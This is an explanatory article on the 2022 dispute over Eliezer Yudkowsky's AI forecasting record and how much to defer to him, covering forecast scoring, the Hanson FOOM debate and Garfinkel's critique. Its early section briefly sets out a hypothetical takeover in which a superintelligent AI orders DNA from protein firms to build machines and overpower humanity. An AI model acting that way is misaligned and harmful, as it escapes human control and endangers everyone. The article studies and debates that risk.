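# The 2022 debate over Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI forecasting record: Jotto999, Ben Garfinkel and the question of deference

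## What the dispute was about and how forecasts are scored

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who has argued since the early 2000s that artificial intelligence could kill everyone. In May and June 2022, two internet forum posts questioned how far people should trust his predictions. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, by the pseudonymous forecaster Jotto999 (2022), argued that Yudkowsky implied he had a forecasting record that he did not have. A month later, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022), argued that Yudkowsky's past predictions gave no reason to defer to him more than to other informed people. Both posts set off long arguments, and Yudkowsky replied to the first.

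In their posts, Jotto999 and Garfinkel both disputed the authority of Yudkowsky's judgment about AI risk. Neither tried to show that AI is safe, and Garfinkel wrote that the risk deserved extremely serious attention.

### The people

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, and in 2009 he founded the discussion site LessWrong, where Jotto999's post appeared. He did not attend high school or college. Garfinkel guessed that Yudkowsky had spent more time thinking about AI risk than anyone else, and named him and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the two people most responsible for developing and spreading concern about it.

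Yudkowsky lists his reasons in *AGI ruin*, which he posted in June 2022. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. He expects such a system to go well past human ability, as AlphaZero did in the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. He thinks a system far enough ahead could find some way to overpower people. In his usual example, it emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then builds tiny machines from the results. Engineers normally learn from failure, but this failure would kill everyone, so the first serious attempt has to work. He thinks holding back would not help for long, because about two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Any good behaviour that developers train into a weak, safe system also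 has to persist in a powerful one, under conditions they could not safely test.

Yudkowsky's standard for success is low. He would accept a system that performed some enormous, world-securing task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. But he claims that nobody is on course to solve it in time. This argument contains few dated predictions, which is one reason people who wanted to check his judgment looked elsewhere.

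Jotto999, who wrote the post, came from competitive forecasting. In *Forecasting Newsletter*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2022) described Jotto999 as an experienced user of Metaculus, a public website where people record probability forecasts that the site later scores. Jotto999's Metaculus profile dates from May 2018 and showed 4,203 predictions by June 2026.

Garfinkel worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that left the University of Oxford in 2021 to become an independent non-profit. In GovAI's 2021 review, he described becoming Acting Director after five years there, and he later became Director. He estimated the existential risk this century from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals do not match what people want, to be in the low-to-mid single digits of per cent, which he said was still, in a sense, extremely high.

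### From November 2021 to June 2022

The immediate background was a published argument between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback. MIRI (2021) posted the transcript on 22 November 2021. It began with Yudkowsky's running commentary on Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*. "Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Christiano expected fairly continuous progress, while Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump.

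Christiano had written that the real disagreement concerned the years before superintelligence, and that a slow takeoff would mean AI changing the world sooner. Yudkowsky (2021) called that phrasing disingenuous. He replied that the effects come sooner relative to superintelligence, but that people who expect a slow takeoff usually place them later relative to today. The timing of the disagreement matters for scoring, because observers can compare two people's predictions before a superintelligence exists only if the two disagree about the years leading up to it.

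Yudkowsky had already debated the economist Robin Hanson in 2008 over whether one small AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, in what became known as the FOOM debate. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, retells that debate as a prelude. In its account, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with inventions building on one another over decades. During the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky said he had come off better than Hanson, a remark Jotto999 later quoted against him.

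Yudkowsky published the essay known as "Death with Dignity" for April Fool's Day 2022, but the joke was limited to the title and a closing answer. The rest was bleak and sincere. He argued that survival was out of reach, so people should aim to fail with more dignity, which he measured by humanity's log odds of survival. On that scale, doubling a tiny chance counts as much as doubling a slightly larger one, so work still had a point even when success looked hopeless. Garfinkel took the essay to express a virtually 100% chance of extinction, and wrote most of his own post in response to it.

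Jotto999's post appeared on 20 May. Yudkowsky (2022) published *AGI ruin*, his list of reasons to expect doom, on LessWrong on 5 June. Garfinkel's post followed on 19 June on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and it directs a good deal of money and talent at AI risk. Garfinkel acknowledged that his critique overlapped with Jotto999's, but Jotto999 had started from an objection to Yudkowsky's remarks about other people's forecasts, while Garfinkel objected to the effect of a very confident prediction of doom on those who heard it.

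### Scoring a forecast

Before an event, someone writes a question with a deadline and rules for deciding the answer, and forecasters enter probabilities. Afterwards, someone applies the rules to decide the answer, which is called resolving the question. One of Jotto's questions on Metaculus asked whether General Electric would file for bankruptcy before 18 September 2024; 97 people forecast, and it resolved to "No". Even a precisely worded question can be annulled. Metaculus annulled another of Jotto's questions, which asked for the US labour force participation rate in October 2025, though that quantity is well defined.

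With enough resolved questions, one can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 80% if about 80% of the events they gave that probability happened. Good calibration alone does not make forecasts informative. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which days are more likely to be rainy.

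The Brier score also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. Take the stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the result:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who forecasts 50% for everything scores 0.25 every time, so a long-run average above 0.25 is worse than claiming to know nothing.

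Because errors are squared, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes 80% and says so, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she says 99% to look bold, it worsens to about 0.196, because she would score 0.98 in the one case in five where the event doesn't happen. If she says 60% to look prudent, it worsens to 0.20.

A handful of forecasts is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill. If a forecaster gives 80% to five unrelated events, and 80% is exactly right for each, there is still a 26% chance that three or fewer of them happen. Three hits out of five give an average Brier score of 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Over a hundred such questions, the chance of doing worse than 0.25 falls below one in five thousand.

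Luck can also make a forecaster look better than they are. A person who says 80% about five events that are really coin tosses will see at least four of them happen about 19% of the time, and will then look at least as accurate as they claimed to be. If 32 pundits each call five coin tosses, on average one gets all five right, and people remember that pundit's predictions. Forecasts about AI are also seldom independent of each other. If somebody makes five predictions that all rest on the idea that larger neural networks keep improving, one fact about the world can make all five come true, so the five successes are weaker evidence of skill than five unrelated ones would be.

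Questions also differ in difficulty, so a bare score means little without a comparison on the same questions. A list of forecasters' credentials from September 2022, which Sempere (2022) hosts, shows how practitioners handle this. It gives Jonathan Mann a Brier score of 0.155 on the site Good Judgment Open, where the median on his questions was 0.247. Juan Cambeiro scored 0.25 against a median of 0.317. (That site adds up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", so its scores run from 0 to 2, and always saying 50% would earn 0.5.)

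Cambeiro is also a superforecaster, a term that came out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters have proven records of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two. Nobody has a comparable record on thirty-year questions about AI, because too few of them have had time to resolve. Nobody would survive to score a correct forecast of human extinction.

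### Deference, and why the number mattered

Most people who worry about AI have not worked through the technical case. Instead they defer, adopting someone else's view, wholly or in part, because that person seems more likely to be right. EA Forum's *Epistemic deference* adds that one can defer while ignoring the other person's reasons, or even finding them unpersuasive. People were already discussing the topic that spring. A week before Jotto999's post, Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Deferring*, had distinguished this kind of deference from obeying a boss or a law, which does not require believing in the decision.

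Deference comes in degrees, and the degree can greatly change a person's conclusion. Suppose a newcomer's own reading suggests a 5% risk of extinction from AI, and she then learns that Yudkowsky puts it at about 99%. If she gives his number a tenth of the weight in a weighted average, she ends up at 14%. If she gives it half, she ends up at 52%. The result is her all-things-considered view, which is her credence (the probability she assigns) after allowing for what others think. The two results differ only because of how much she trusts Yudkowsky's judgment, since she has the same information about AI in both cases.

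This opinion is hard for a newcomer to form. To evaluate the argument in *AGI ruin*, she would need views on how machine learning systems behave outside their training conditions, what nanotechnology makes possible, and whether rival laboratories can restrain one another. Cotton-Barratt recommends deferring early on when learning a field, but only if the field has something like an agreed framework for measuring progress. Yudkowsky himself says that AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue what people want, still lacks one, so a beginner has less reason to trust a teacher in this field, even though she especially needs one.

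Cotton-Barratt also warned about chains of deference. When people repeat a view without mentioning where they got it, a listener may count ten independent judgments where there is only one. Garfinkel suspected that something like this was happening with Yudkowsky's pessimism. He worried most about new members of the community, who might not know how widely opinions in the field varied. He also noted that Yudkowsky had often warned against excessive deference.

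In the comments, Garfinkel insisted that the difference between a 5% and a 99% risk matters, even if either is appalling, because most of his readers already accepted that AI risk was serious. Another commenter gave the example of preventing a pandemic that could end humanity, which saves the long-term future only if AI does not destroy it anyway. On this count, the work keeps 95% of its value if the risk from AI is 5%, but only 1% if the risk is 99%. A funder who moved from 5% to 99% would have grounds to take most of their money out of biosecurity, and would do great harm if the higher figure were wrong. Garfinkel also listed other harms, including anxiety, alienation and a reputation for cultishness. Underestimating the risk would be at least as grave a mistake, because a community that planned around 5% when the truth was near 99% would waste whatever time it had.

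### One phrase, two questions

Whether Yudkowsky had a scored record in 2022 can be checked by counting his numerical forecasts on questions with clear resolutions. Deciding how much weight his risk estimates deserve takes judgment, because it depends on the quality of his arguments, how his less formal predictions turned out, and who else there is to listen to.

Establishing what Yudkowsky's forecasting record is does not settle how much to defer to him. A missing record, unlike a bad one, gives readers no evidence of whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Lacking a record was also normal. One commenter who agreed with Jotto999's central point objected that the post focused too much on Yudkowsky, when few people in the community had significant forecasting records. Someone can also deserve great credit for their insights and still be a poor source of probabilities. When a critic praised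 Yudkowsky's early insights, Garfinkel replied that being an unusually innovative thinker is different from having credences that merit unusual weight.

People in the debate often treated the two questions as one, largely because both sides used the term "track record". Jotto999 meant a set of scored, numerical forecasts, and said Yudkowsky had none that deserved the term. Garfinkel meant anything a person had got right or wrong over the years, and called Yudkowsky's record mixed at best. A reader could accept both claims, though they sound contradictory, or could accept Jotto999's claim and still think Yudkowsky was the best guide available.

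## Jotto999's case that Yudkowsky had no forecasting record

*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* opens with an imaginary financial pundit who keeps warning of trouble in the markets and says a recession may be coming, but that nobody can predict when. Whenever share prices fall, he reminds everyone that he warned them. Jotto999 thought Yudkowsky was claiming credit for predicting AI progress in much the same way.

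Jotto999 set four requirements for anyone who wants credit as a forecaster. The forecaster must register forecasts before the event and word them clearly enough that people agree on whether it happened. He must also give probabilities, because nobody can check calibration without them, and make enough forecasts to rule out a fluke or cherry-picking. The pundit meets only the requirement to speak in advance.

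The post then quotes three of Yudkowsky's comments. On 18 April 2022, when the Metaculus forecast for "weak" AGI had just shortened by about five years, he wrote that being a slightly better Bayesian means watching other people "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" that you had jumped to six years before. On 12 May the forecast moved again, after DeepMind announced Gato, a single system that could both play games and handle language. Yudkowsky wrote that he had not updated, and that others could have worked it out sooner. In the third comment, from his 2021 argument with Christiano, he listed his own successes, including the debate with Hanson, and suggested that Christiano could start producing "a track record like this" by making bold predictions about the next five years.

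Jotto999's main objection was that Metaculus users had published numerical forecasts anyone could score, while Yudkowsky called them slow without publishing his own. Entering a forecast would have taken him a few minutes, since a user only has to drag some sliders to draw a distribution over dates. Some people said Yudkowsky lacked the time to keep up with forecasting. Jotto999 replied that Yudkowsky was the one claiming to be more accurate, on the subject he considered the most important of the era, and that he seemed to be following the news anyway. Jotto999 thought he should open a public Metaculus profile and start getting feedback.

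### Why Yudkowsky would not name years

Yudkowsky (2021) had already explained in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* why he avoided giving dates. He thought that naming particular years was cognitively harmful, and he feared that turning his intuitions into probabilities would produce numbers "stupider" than the intuitions. He also said that AGI timelines were bad for people's mental health and that others might cope with them worse than he did. He conceded only that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median date for AGI well before 2050.

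Jotto999 replied that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, as Tetlock's research had found, and that someone who never tests their intuitions can't know how good they are. On mental health, Jotto999 replied that Yudkowsky had been telling people for years that they were doomed. The second reply seems right, since leaving out the year did little to protect readers of "Death with Dignity".

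The reply about practice is weaker, because practice helps most when feedback comes quickly, and the arrival of AGI will provide feedback only once. A commenter, adamShimi, also thought that Yudkowsky lacked the information for a precise forecast. Jotto999 answered that an uncertain person should give a wider distribution, and that even a wide one would have shown how far Yudkowsky disagreed with Metaculus. adamShimi replied that someone's model of AI may support only qualitative conclusions, and compared forcing a precise forecast out of such a model to picking one of an equation's many solutions and calling it "the" solution.

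Others had told Jotto999 that short-range questions cannot show how good someone's judgment is over decades. Jotto999 asked readers to imagine two groups, one well calibrated on three-year AI questions and one not. Both might do no better than chance on thirty-year questions, but Jotto999 argued that anyone who did better would more likely come from the calibrated group. The argument requires only that skill on short questions carries over slightly to long ones, though Jotto999 offered no measurement of how much it does.

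Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, thought that skill at forecasting narrow AI carries over very little to reasoning about AGI. In his view, AGI is an invention that will start working at some particular time, with no necessary connection to earlier and narrower systems. He guessed that a hundred forecasts about narrow AI benchmarks would supply 1% to 10% of the evidence for judging how well someone reasons about AGI. If Bensinger is right, neither Yudkowsky's lack of such forecasts nor his opponents' surprise at narrow systems such as AlphaGo is much evidence of how well Yudkowsky reasons about AGI.

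### Whether he had claimed a record at all

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who also forecasts AI progress, objected to the statement in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky had "claimed" a great forecasting record. Kokotajlo said he would have laughed at such a claim, but that the post's quotations did not contain one. He read Yudkowsky as claiming to reason better than Metaculus users, not to have a better record. Jotto999 accepted the point, crossed out "claimed" and wrote "implied".

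Christiano thought Yudkowsky had implied a lot by describing people who found Christiano's approach persuasive as the kind who get "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo and GPT-3. He replied that as early as 2013 he had expected computers to beat the best Go players within a few years, and that inside OpenAI he had given at least a 25% chance to language models scaling as well as they did. He added that these recollections should not convince anyone else, and the same is true of Yudkowsky's.

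Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky that the Metaculus forecast should have moved before Gato, since Gato's components were already public. David Johnston, who had forecast on the question, had waited because he doubted that anyone would bother to combine language and game-playing in one system, as the question required. Gato showed that someone would, and he moved his estimate from 2034 to 2026. Gato was therefore news even to someone who already believed the combination was feasible.

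### The April–May shift as a prediction

Yudkowsky replied that he had made a successful advance prediction, "if something of a meta one". His April post had asked what Metaculus would predict in three years' time, which implied that its forecast would move again, and it did within a month.

His underlying point about probability is sound. Someone who expects next year's evidence to move her estimate from 2042 to 2037 already has a reason to say 2037. A good forecaster's estimates will still change over time, but if outsiders can predict the direction, that is a sign of error.

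Eli Tyre answered that a question is too easy to reinterpret afterwards. If the Metaculus forecast had not moved for three years, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking, and most people would have forgotten the post. A commenter called artifex added that the prediction was too easy. Metaculus's AGI forecasts fluctuate so much that artifex gave an 80% chance of a five-year shortening at some point within three years, and an 85% chance of a five-year lengthening. Both soon happened. The forecast on a general AI question went from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 that September, and later came back to 2038.

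To show a drift, Yudkowsky would have needed to say where the forecast would stand on a fixed date, and with what probability. The December 2021 essay is better evidence for him. Bensinger at first said that Yudkowsky had not clearly stated his view in advance, then corrected himself because "well before 2050" was on record before the Metaculus forecast moved from 2052 to 2035. Bensinger thought this deserved a small update in Yudkowsky's favour. That seems fair, though the forecast's move toward Yudkowsky's view does not show that the view is correct.

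### Whether good judgment needs a score

One commenter, lc, argued that someone warning about AI could only lose by publicly predicting dates, since critics would use a failed date to dismiss him and a correct one would earn him no credit because everyone would be dead. Another, swarriner, replied that Yudkowsky's name was already synonymous with AI doom, so staying vague about dates did little to protect him.

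Donald Hobson defended unscored predictions by arguing that someone who said in 1970 that future progress would be in computers and not rockets was clearly right, even though that claim is hard to turn into one objective question. Jotto999 suggested a basket of questions instead, such as the cost of lifting a kilogram into space against the cost of a unit of computation. Bensinger shared and endorsed a list of points from Elizabeth van Nostrand. She wrote that narrow forecasts suit only a small subset of problems and that people can have valuable models without them. But she added that such forecasts are much harder to fake, and that taking credit for vague predictions is still a mistake.

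A forecasting record is hardest to establish on extinction. Jotto999 thought that estimates near 99% were too high by a factor of roughly 1,000 in odds, which would make the right figure about 9%. The commenter MondSemmel asked how anyone could demonstrate calibration on such a question. The same difficulty applies to the 9% figure, since forecasters with good scores earned them on other subjects.

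People also looked for any record that existed. The commenter niplav found two lost bets and no wins in a public registry, and a Metaculus profile with no resolved predictions. One of the lost bets was at even odds. In the other, Yudkowsky had staked 1 to win 20, a bet worth taking at any probability above about 5%, so losing it is only weak evidence of poor forecasting. In Yudkowsky's favour, Peter McCluskey recalled that he had bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the market hit its low for the year. The later bets with Christiano and Bryan Caplan, which Jotto999 praised, were also too few to measure calibration.

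The commenter David Manheim objected to the post's focus on Yudkowsky but agreed with its main point, that almost none of the confidence in the community's predictions was based on calibration data. Bensinger's complaint that Jotto999 applied the strict standard unevenly belongs with the reception of Garfinkel's post.

### The FOOM debate as a test

The debate with Hanson was the main item in Yudkowsky's unscored record. It ran on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and the two debated live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. MIRI collected the material in a 2013 book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

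Yudkowsky expected that one AI would at some point improve itself, within weeks or hours, until it was far more intelligent than anything else and could do decades of technological work in a short time. He pictured a small team reaching this point through a few deep insights. He thought hardware would hardly limit the team, because he guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's.

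Hanson also expected machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously, but he thought the growth would spread across an economy of AIs and their owners. He expected progress to come from many small innovations, growing computing power and accumulated knowledge. He thought emulations, human brains scanned and run as software, were slightly more likely to arrive first than hand-coded AI.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review posted on LessWrong in 2023, searched the book for predictions that could be checked against later evidence. Yudkowsky clearly won on Cyc, a project that tried to build intelligence by entering millions of facts by hand. Hanson had found it promising, while Yudkowsky had dismissed nearly all of it as bogus. Yudkowsky also looked better on emulations, which seemed as distant as ever.

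The reviewer sided with Hanson on the points that mattered more to whether an intelligence explosion could happen inside one project. Yudkowsky had expected AI systems to differ so much that an improvement to one would seldom help another. But most of the field converged on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer, so better techniques could spread quickly. Yudkowsky had also considered algorithms far more important than computing power, but the systems that transformed the field after 2012 depended on enormous increases in computation. Overall, the reviewer judged Hanson slightly more accurate.

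Commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* disputed several of these rulings. One would have given Yudkowsky the point about sharing knowledge, because developers mostly train new systems from scratch. Another imagined sending either modern chips or modern research papers back to 2008, and guessed that the papers would have helped more. Fifteen years later, informed people could read the same pages and still disagree about who had won, which supports Jotto999's complaint about unscored records.

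Yudkowsky's memory of his own arguments was also hard to check. In a later discussion, he said GPT-3 had shown reality to be even further toward his side of the debate than his own position had been, because a simple design generalised so widely. He recalled having argued to Hanson that humans design cars without a special brain region for it. The reviewer searched the book for "car" and "cortex" and could not find the argument, though Yudkowsky had certainly predicted that human-level AI would work across many fields.

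### The verdicts of 2022

Christiano's verdict was mixed, but he thought Yudkowsky's overall view in 2008 had held up better than Hanson's, especially on whether general methods would beat systems engineered for each task. Hanson's timeline looked particularly bad to him. Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human level, then extrapolated to centuries. Melanie Mitchell, for instance, had put progress on analogical reasoning at 5% in twenty years, which implies four hundred years in all. Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten puzzles of the kind she had studied, and it got nine right.

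But Christiano thought Yudkowsky was losing on the central question of whether a small group could suddenly take over the world. AI projects now cost billions of dollars, and to him it looked even less likely than in 2008 that nine people could do it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3. Ten months later, another commenter counted about 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list. Habryka called this "definitely counterevidence" and said he had already moved away from his earlier view.

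Kokotajlo was kinder to Yudkowsky. He recalled that most people in 2008 had thought AGI was impossible, unimportant or 50 to 100 years away, and that Yudkowsky had been right to call it important and closer than that. After reading Christiano's list, he agreed that Hanson had done better on some points, so the result depended on how much weight each point deserved.

Garfinkel was harsher in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. He criticised Yudkowsky's confidence in the "brain in a box" scenario, in which a single system's abilities grow by many orders of magnitude while the rest of the world stands still. He later clarified that he thought a very high credence in fast takeoff was unreasonable at the time because the early arguments had large gaps, and that he was not claiming a consensus against it. His criticism would hold even if a fast takeoff eventually happened.

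### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 supports

The evidence on spending favours Hanson, because the giant data-centre boom looks nothing like a team in a basement. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, checked the assumptions behind Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which Yudkowsky had attacked in his 2021 essay. Cotra and another forecaster, Tom Davidson, had come close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy, and so had more or less predicted the boom.

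Yudkowsky's view holds up better on algorithms. The same retrospective found that they had improved by about 200% a year, while the forecast had assumed 30%. Over five years, the actual rate compounds to a gain of about 240 times, compared with less than four times at the assumed rate. Yudkowsky was right that better methods could matter enormously, although the gains came from a large industry that was also buying all the hardware it could get.

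AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that develop them and do some of the research. Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected AI to speed up its own development. So far this has happened as Hanson expected, with companies selling similar tools to outsiders and several developers staying close together at the front. Christiano made the same observation in 2022 about Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. This doesn't rule out a sudden jump once AI can do the research without people. Yudkowsky said only that the jump would come "at some point", so its absence by 2026, or by any other year, doesn't make his forecast wrong.

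In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded one of the points against him, agreeing that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from the level of a "village idiot" to that of Einstein. Christiano had said in 2022 that Yudkowsky's expectation of a short gap was faring poorly. Yudkowsky added that the gap still made up less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He put no date or probability on what would come next.

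## Garfinkel's case against special deference to Yudkowsky

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk deserve no more deference than those of any other intelligent person who has studied the question at length. This was a narrower claim than some of his critics took it to be, since it still gave Yudkowsky's views the weight of any other informed person's. Garfinkel thought it would be somewhat better to rely on the average view of such people. He called even that far from optimal, because some of them deserve more weight than others, and because people who expect little danger may never spend years on the subject, which would push the average estimate of risk up.

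Garfinkel gave six examples of what he saw as Yudkowsky's tendency to state dramatic views with too much confidence. He called the examples cherry-picked, and said a fuller survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something in the post. Yudkowsky had no time to check the draft, and the long comment thread contains no recognisable reply from him. Habryka and Bensinger did much of the defending.

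### Nanotechnology and the first AGI project

In an essay he last revised in about 1999, when he was around twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He was virtually certain that someone would misuse it, thought it powerful enough to destroy the planet, and wanted superintelligence to come first. Garfinkel understood this to be a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded. Garfinkel included the example despite Yudkowsky's age at the time because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's current prediction about AI. In both cases Yudkowsky expected a new technology to kill everyone soon, and few other people agreed.

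Habryka compared this to digging up someone's high-school essays, and said that at that age he had believed any given nuclear power plant would quite likely explode within the year. On his website, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Another commenter answered that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from one's record. That is true, but the disowning does bear on whether Yudkowsky would make the same mistake again. Garfinkel later added that teenagers with silly opinions seldom start an organisation and devote years of work to them. Bensinger agreed that this showed confidence, but thought it reflected well on Yudkowsky that he had at least acted on his beliefs.

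Bensinger also accepted that the early date fairly counted against Yudkowsky's technology forecasts, even though Eric Drexler, the leading authority on nanotechnology, had been giving dates only a few years later. But he thought "virtual certainty" might refer to some misuse, rather than to misuse that killed everyone, so the date is the stronger evidence against Yudkowsky in this example.

One commenter doubted that survival could count against a prediction of extinction, since nobody would be around to notice if it came true. Another replied with a story about two captives, one of whom is 99% sure that a device in the room is a bomb with a 50% chance of exploding every minute. Twelve hours later, nothing has happened. The first commenter conceded the point. Ten minutes without an explosion should already have lowered the captive's confidence from 99% to about 9%.

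The AGI example dates from 2001, when Yudkowsky's institute guessed that its AI would surpass humans "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". It was planning a new programming language called Flare, and Yudkowsky was writing papers on how to design a mind. In 2005 he still thought a very small team of brilliant people could build AGI from a successor to one of those designs. Garfinkel knew of no promising later work that built on the papers, though he admitted that he had not read them properly.

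Habryka pointed out that the institute had called its date "only a guess" and made it depend on funding. The writer Gwern Branwen, who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, had found Flare ludicrous at the time but said almost no effort went into it. Bensinger called it "very dumb" to expect the institute's first, untested idea to produce AGI, and accepted this as a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's reasoning in 2001.

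Another commenter defended a related forecast from 1999, in which Yudkowsky gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humans. The commenter argued that he was closer than almost everyone else at the time, who would have given the 2020s no chance. That defence has held up well on the date, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky's belief that his own small team would build the AI.

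### Arguments he may have trusted too much

The other examples are harder to judge. They include Yudkowsky's confidence in the FOOM debate and his treatment of the early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive. Yudkowsky recalled putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, but Garfinkel thought the arguments of that time had gaps too large to support such a figure. In particular, they relied on a sudden takeoff. Garfinkel cited a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, in which Yudkowsky listed rapid gains in capability among his premises, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which discusses fast takeoff at length before it turns to an AI's goals.

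Habryka thought the basic argument was sound whether AI took a week or four years to go from human level to far beyond it. He put the chance of doom above 50%, so Yudkowsky's old figure looked too low to him. Readers will see Yudkowsky as overconfident or cautious here depending on whether they already agree with Garfinkel or Habryka about the arguments. The example is therefore of little use to newcomers who can't yet assess the arguments, and Garfinkel was writing mainly for them.

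Garfinkel also cited a survey in which researchers gave less weight to the classic catastrophe scenario than they had on entering the field. Branwen objected that these researchers worked at organisations that would not exist without Yudkowsky, and that far more people took the scenario seriously than when Yudkowsky started. Garfinkel replied by imagining a forecaster who in 2020 gave a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people would have moved their own estimates towards the forecaster's, but not to anywhere near 50%, and the forecaster would probably still have been overconfident.

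The fifth example concerned coherence arguments. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, others can lead them in circles, charging a little for each swap. A capable agent should therefore end up with consistent preferences and act as though it were maximising some measure of value, called a utility function. Yudkowsky put an argument of this kind first in a 2016 introduction to AI risk, to support the idea that advanced AI will single-mindedly pursue a goal.

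Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had objected that this does not follow. A utility function can fit any behaviour if the outcomes are described finely enough, so consistency alone is little help in predicting what an AI will do. But in the comments Shah sketched a better version of the argument, in which people build AI to get things done, which probably requires separate beliefs and goals, and a system with bad goals would then be dangerous. He was more sympathetic to this version and thought Yudkowsky might have had it in mind and compressed it badly, which makes this the weakest of the examples.

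A commenter wanted to add Yudkowsky's certainty about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics to his track record. Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky was too confident, and thought Yudkowsky had been wrong to compare many-worlds with the fact that the Earth goes round the Sun. But Christiano did not see how the example could belong to a track record, because nothing had happened since to test it.

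Garfinkel's last example, that Yudkowsky had never, as far as he knew, publicly taken his misses into account, was overstated. Bensinger pointed to a 20,000-word series of essays on Yudkowsky's early errors, including "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth". Habryka quoted the December 2021 essay on AI timelines, where Yudkowsky mocks "a certain teenaged futurist" who had predicted nanotechnological war before 2015. Garfinkel was looking for a more specific account of what Yudkowsky had learned from the nanotechnology forecast and how he had applied it to AI. Habryka also noted that Yudkowsky still held the views in the disputed examples, so he could hardly confess to them as mistakes.

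### What a list of misses can show

One commenter imagined hiring an investigator to find every bad thing done by Alice, a woman with a reputation for great virtue. The resulting list might make readers think worse of her, but they should think better of her if they had expected a longer one. Readers cannot tell which reaction is right without knowing how hard the investigator looked or what good Alice did.

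Garfinkel later explained that he had listed the examples that came to mind first. Some years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing lists to learn the history of the AI risk community, and came to think that a dramatic, confident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He had planned to present the examples as Yudkowsky's main guiding predictions, but realised he could not defend that claim and called them cherry-picked instead. Habryka objected that the evidence did not cover "each stage", since both clear misses came from the same early period.

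Garfinkel believed that many newcomers thought Yudkowsky had hardly ever been badly wrong. A list like this can correct that impression, though it cannot show how often he is right. One commenter who was new to the subject said they had not known of such glaring mispredictions.

### Originality and calibration

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo downvoted the post. He ranked Yudkowsky among the handful of people who had thought best about an extremely hard subject, and considered a mixed record "the price of entry" for breaking new ground. He thought other people had cleaner records mainly because they had made no big claims. Ngo accepted that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but he thought that deference on big questions mostly helps people decide which ideas to take seriously, and matters less for choosing exact probabilities.

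Garfinkel did not dispute the praise, but he still distinguished originality from reliable credences. He argued that the first person to take seriously the theory that Covid leaked from a laboratory is not necessarily the best judge of whether it did. Pioneers may grow attached to their ideas, and some are early because they were confident before the evidence justified it. People who are dismissive at first and later come around have at least shown that they can change their minds. Garfinkel still thought that pioneers deserve somewhat more deference than others, other things being equal, but that a poor record could cancel this out.

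Ngo also worried that such scrutiny rewards people who defer to others. Some people state the probability their own reasoning suggests, while others state their all-things-considered view, which takes other people's opinions into account and will usually sound better calibrated. If the community then defers to the second group, it defers to people who are themselves deferring, and it discounts the people who had the ideas. This is a problem for anyone comparing Yudkowsky's 99% with a colleague's 20%, because one number may reflect only a person's own reasoning and the other an all-things-considered view.

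Ngo and Garfinkel disagreed less than the tone of the thread suggests. Ngo did not want anyone to adopt Yudkowsky's literal probabilities. Another commenter, who ranked Yudkowsky among the ten best people to defer to on AGI, advised readers to move towards "we're probably doomed" but not to 99%.

### How much difference the weight makes

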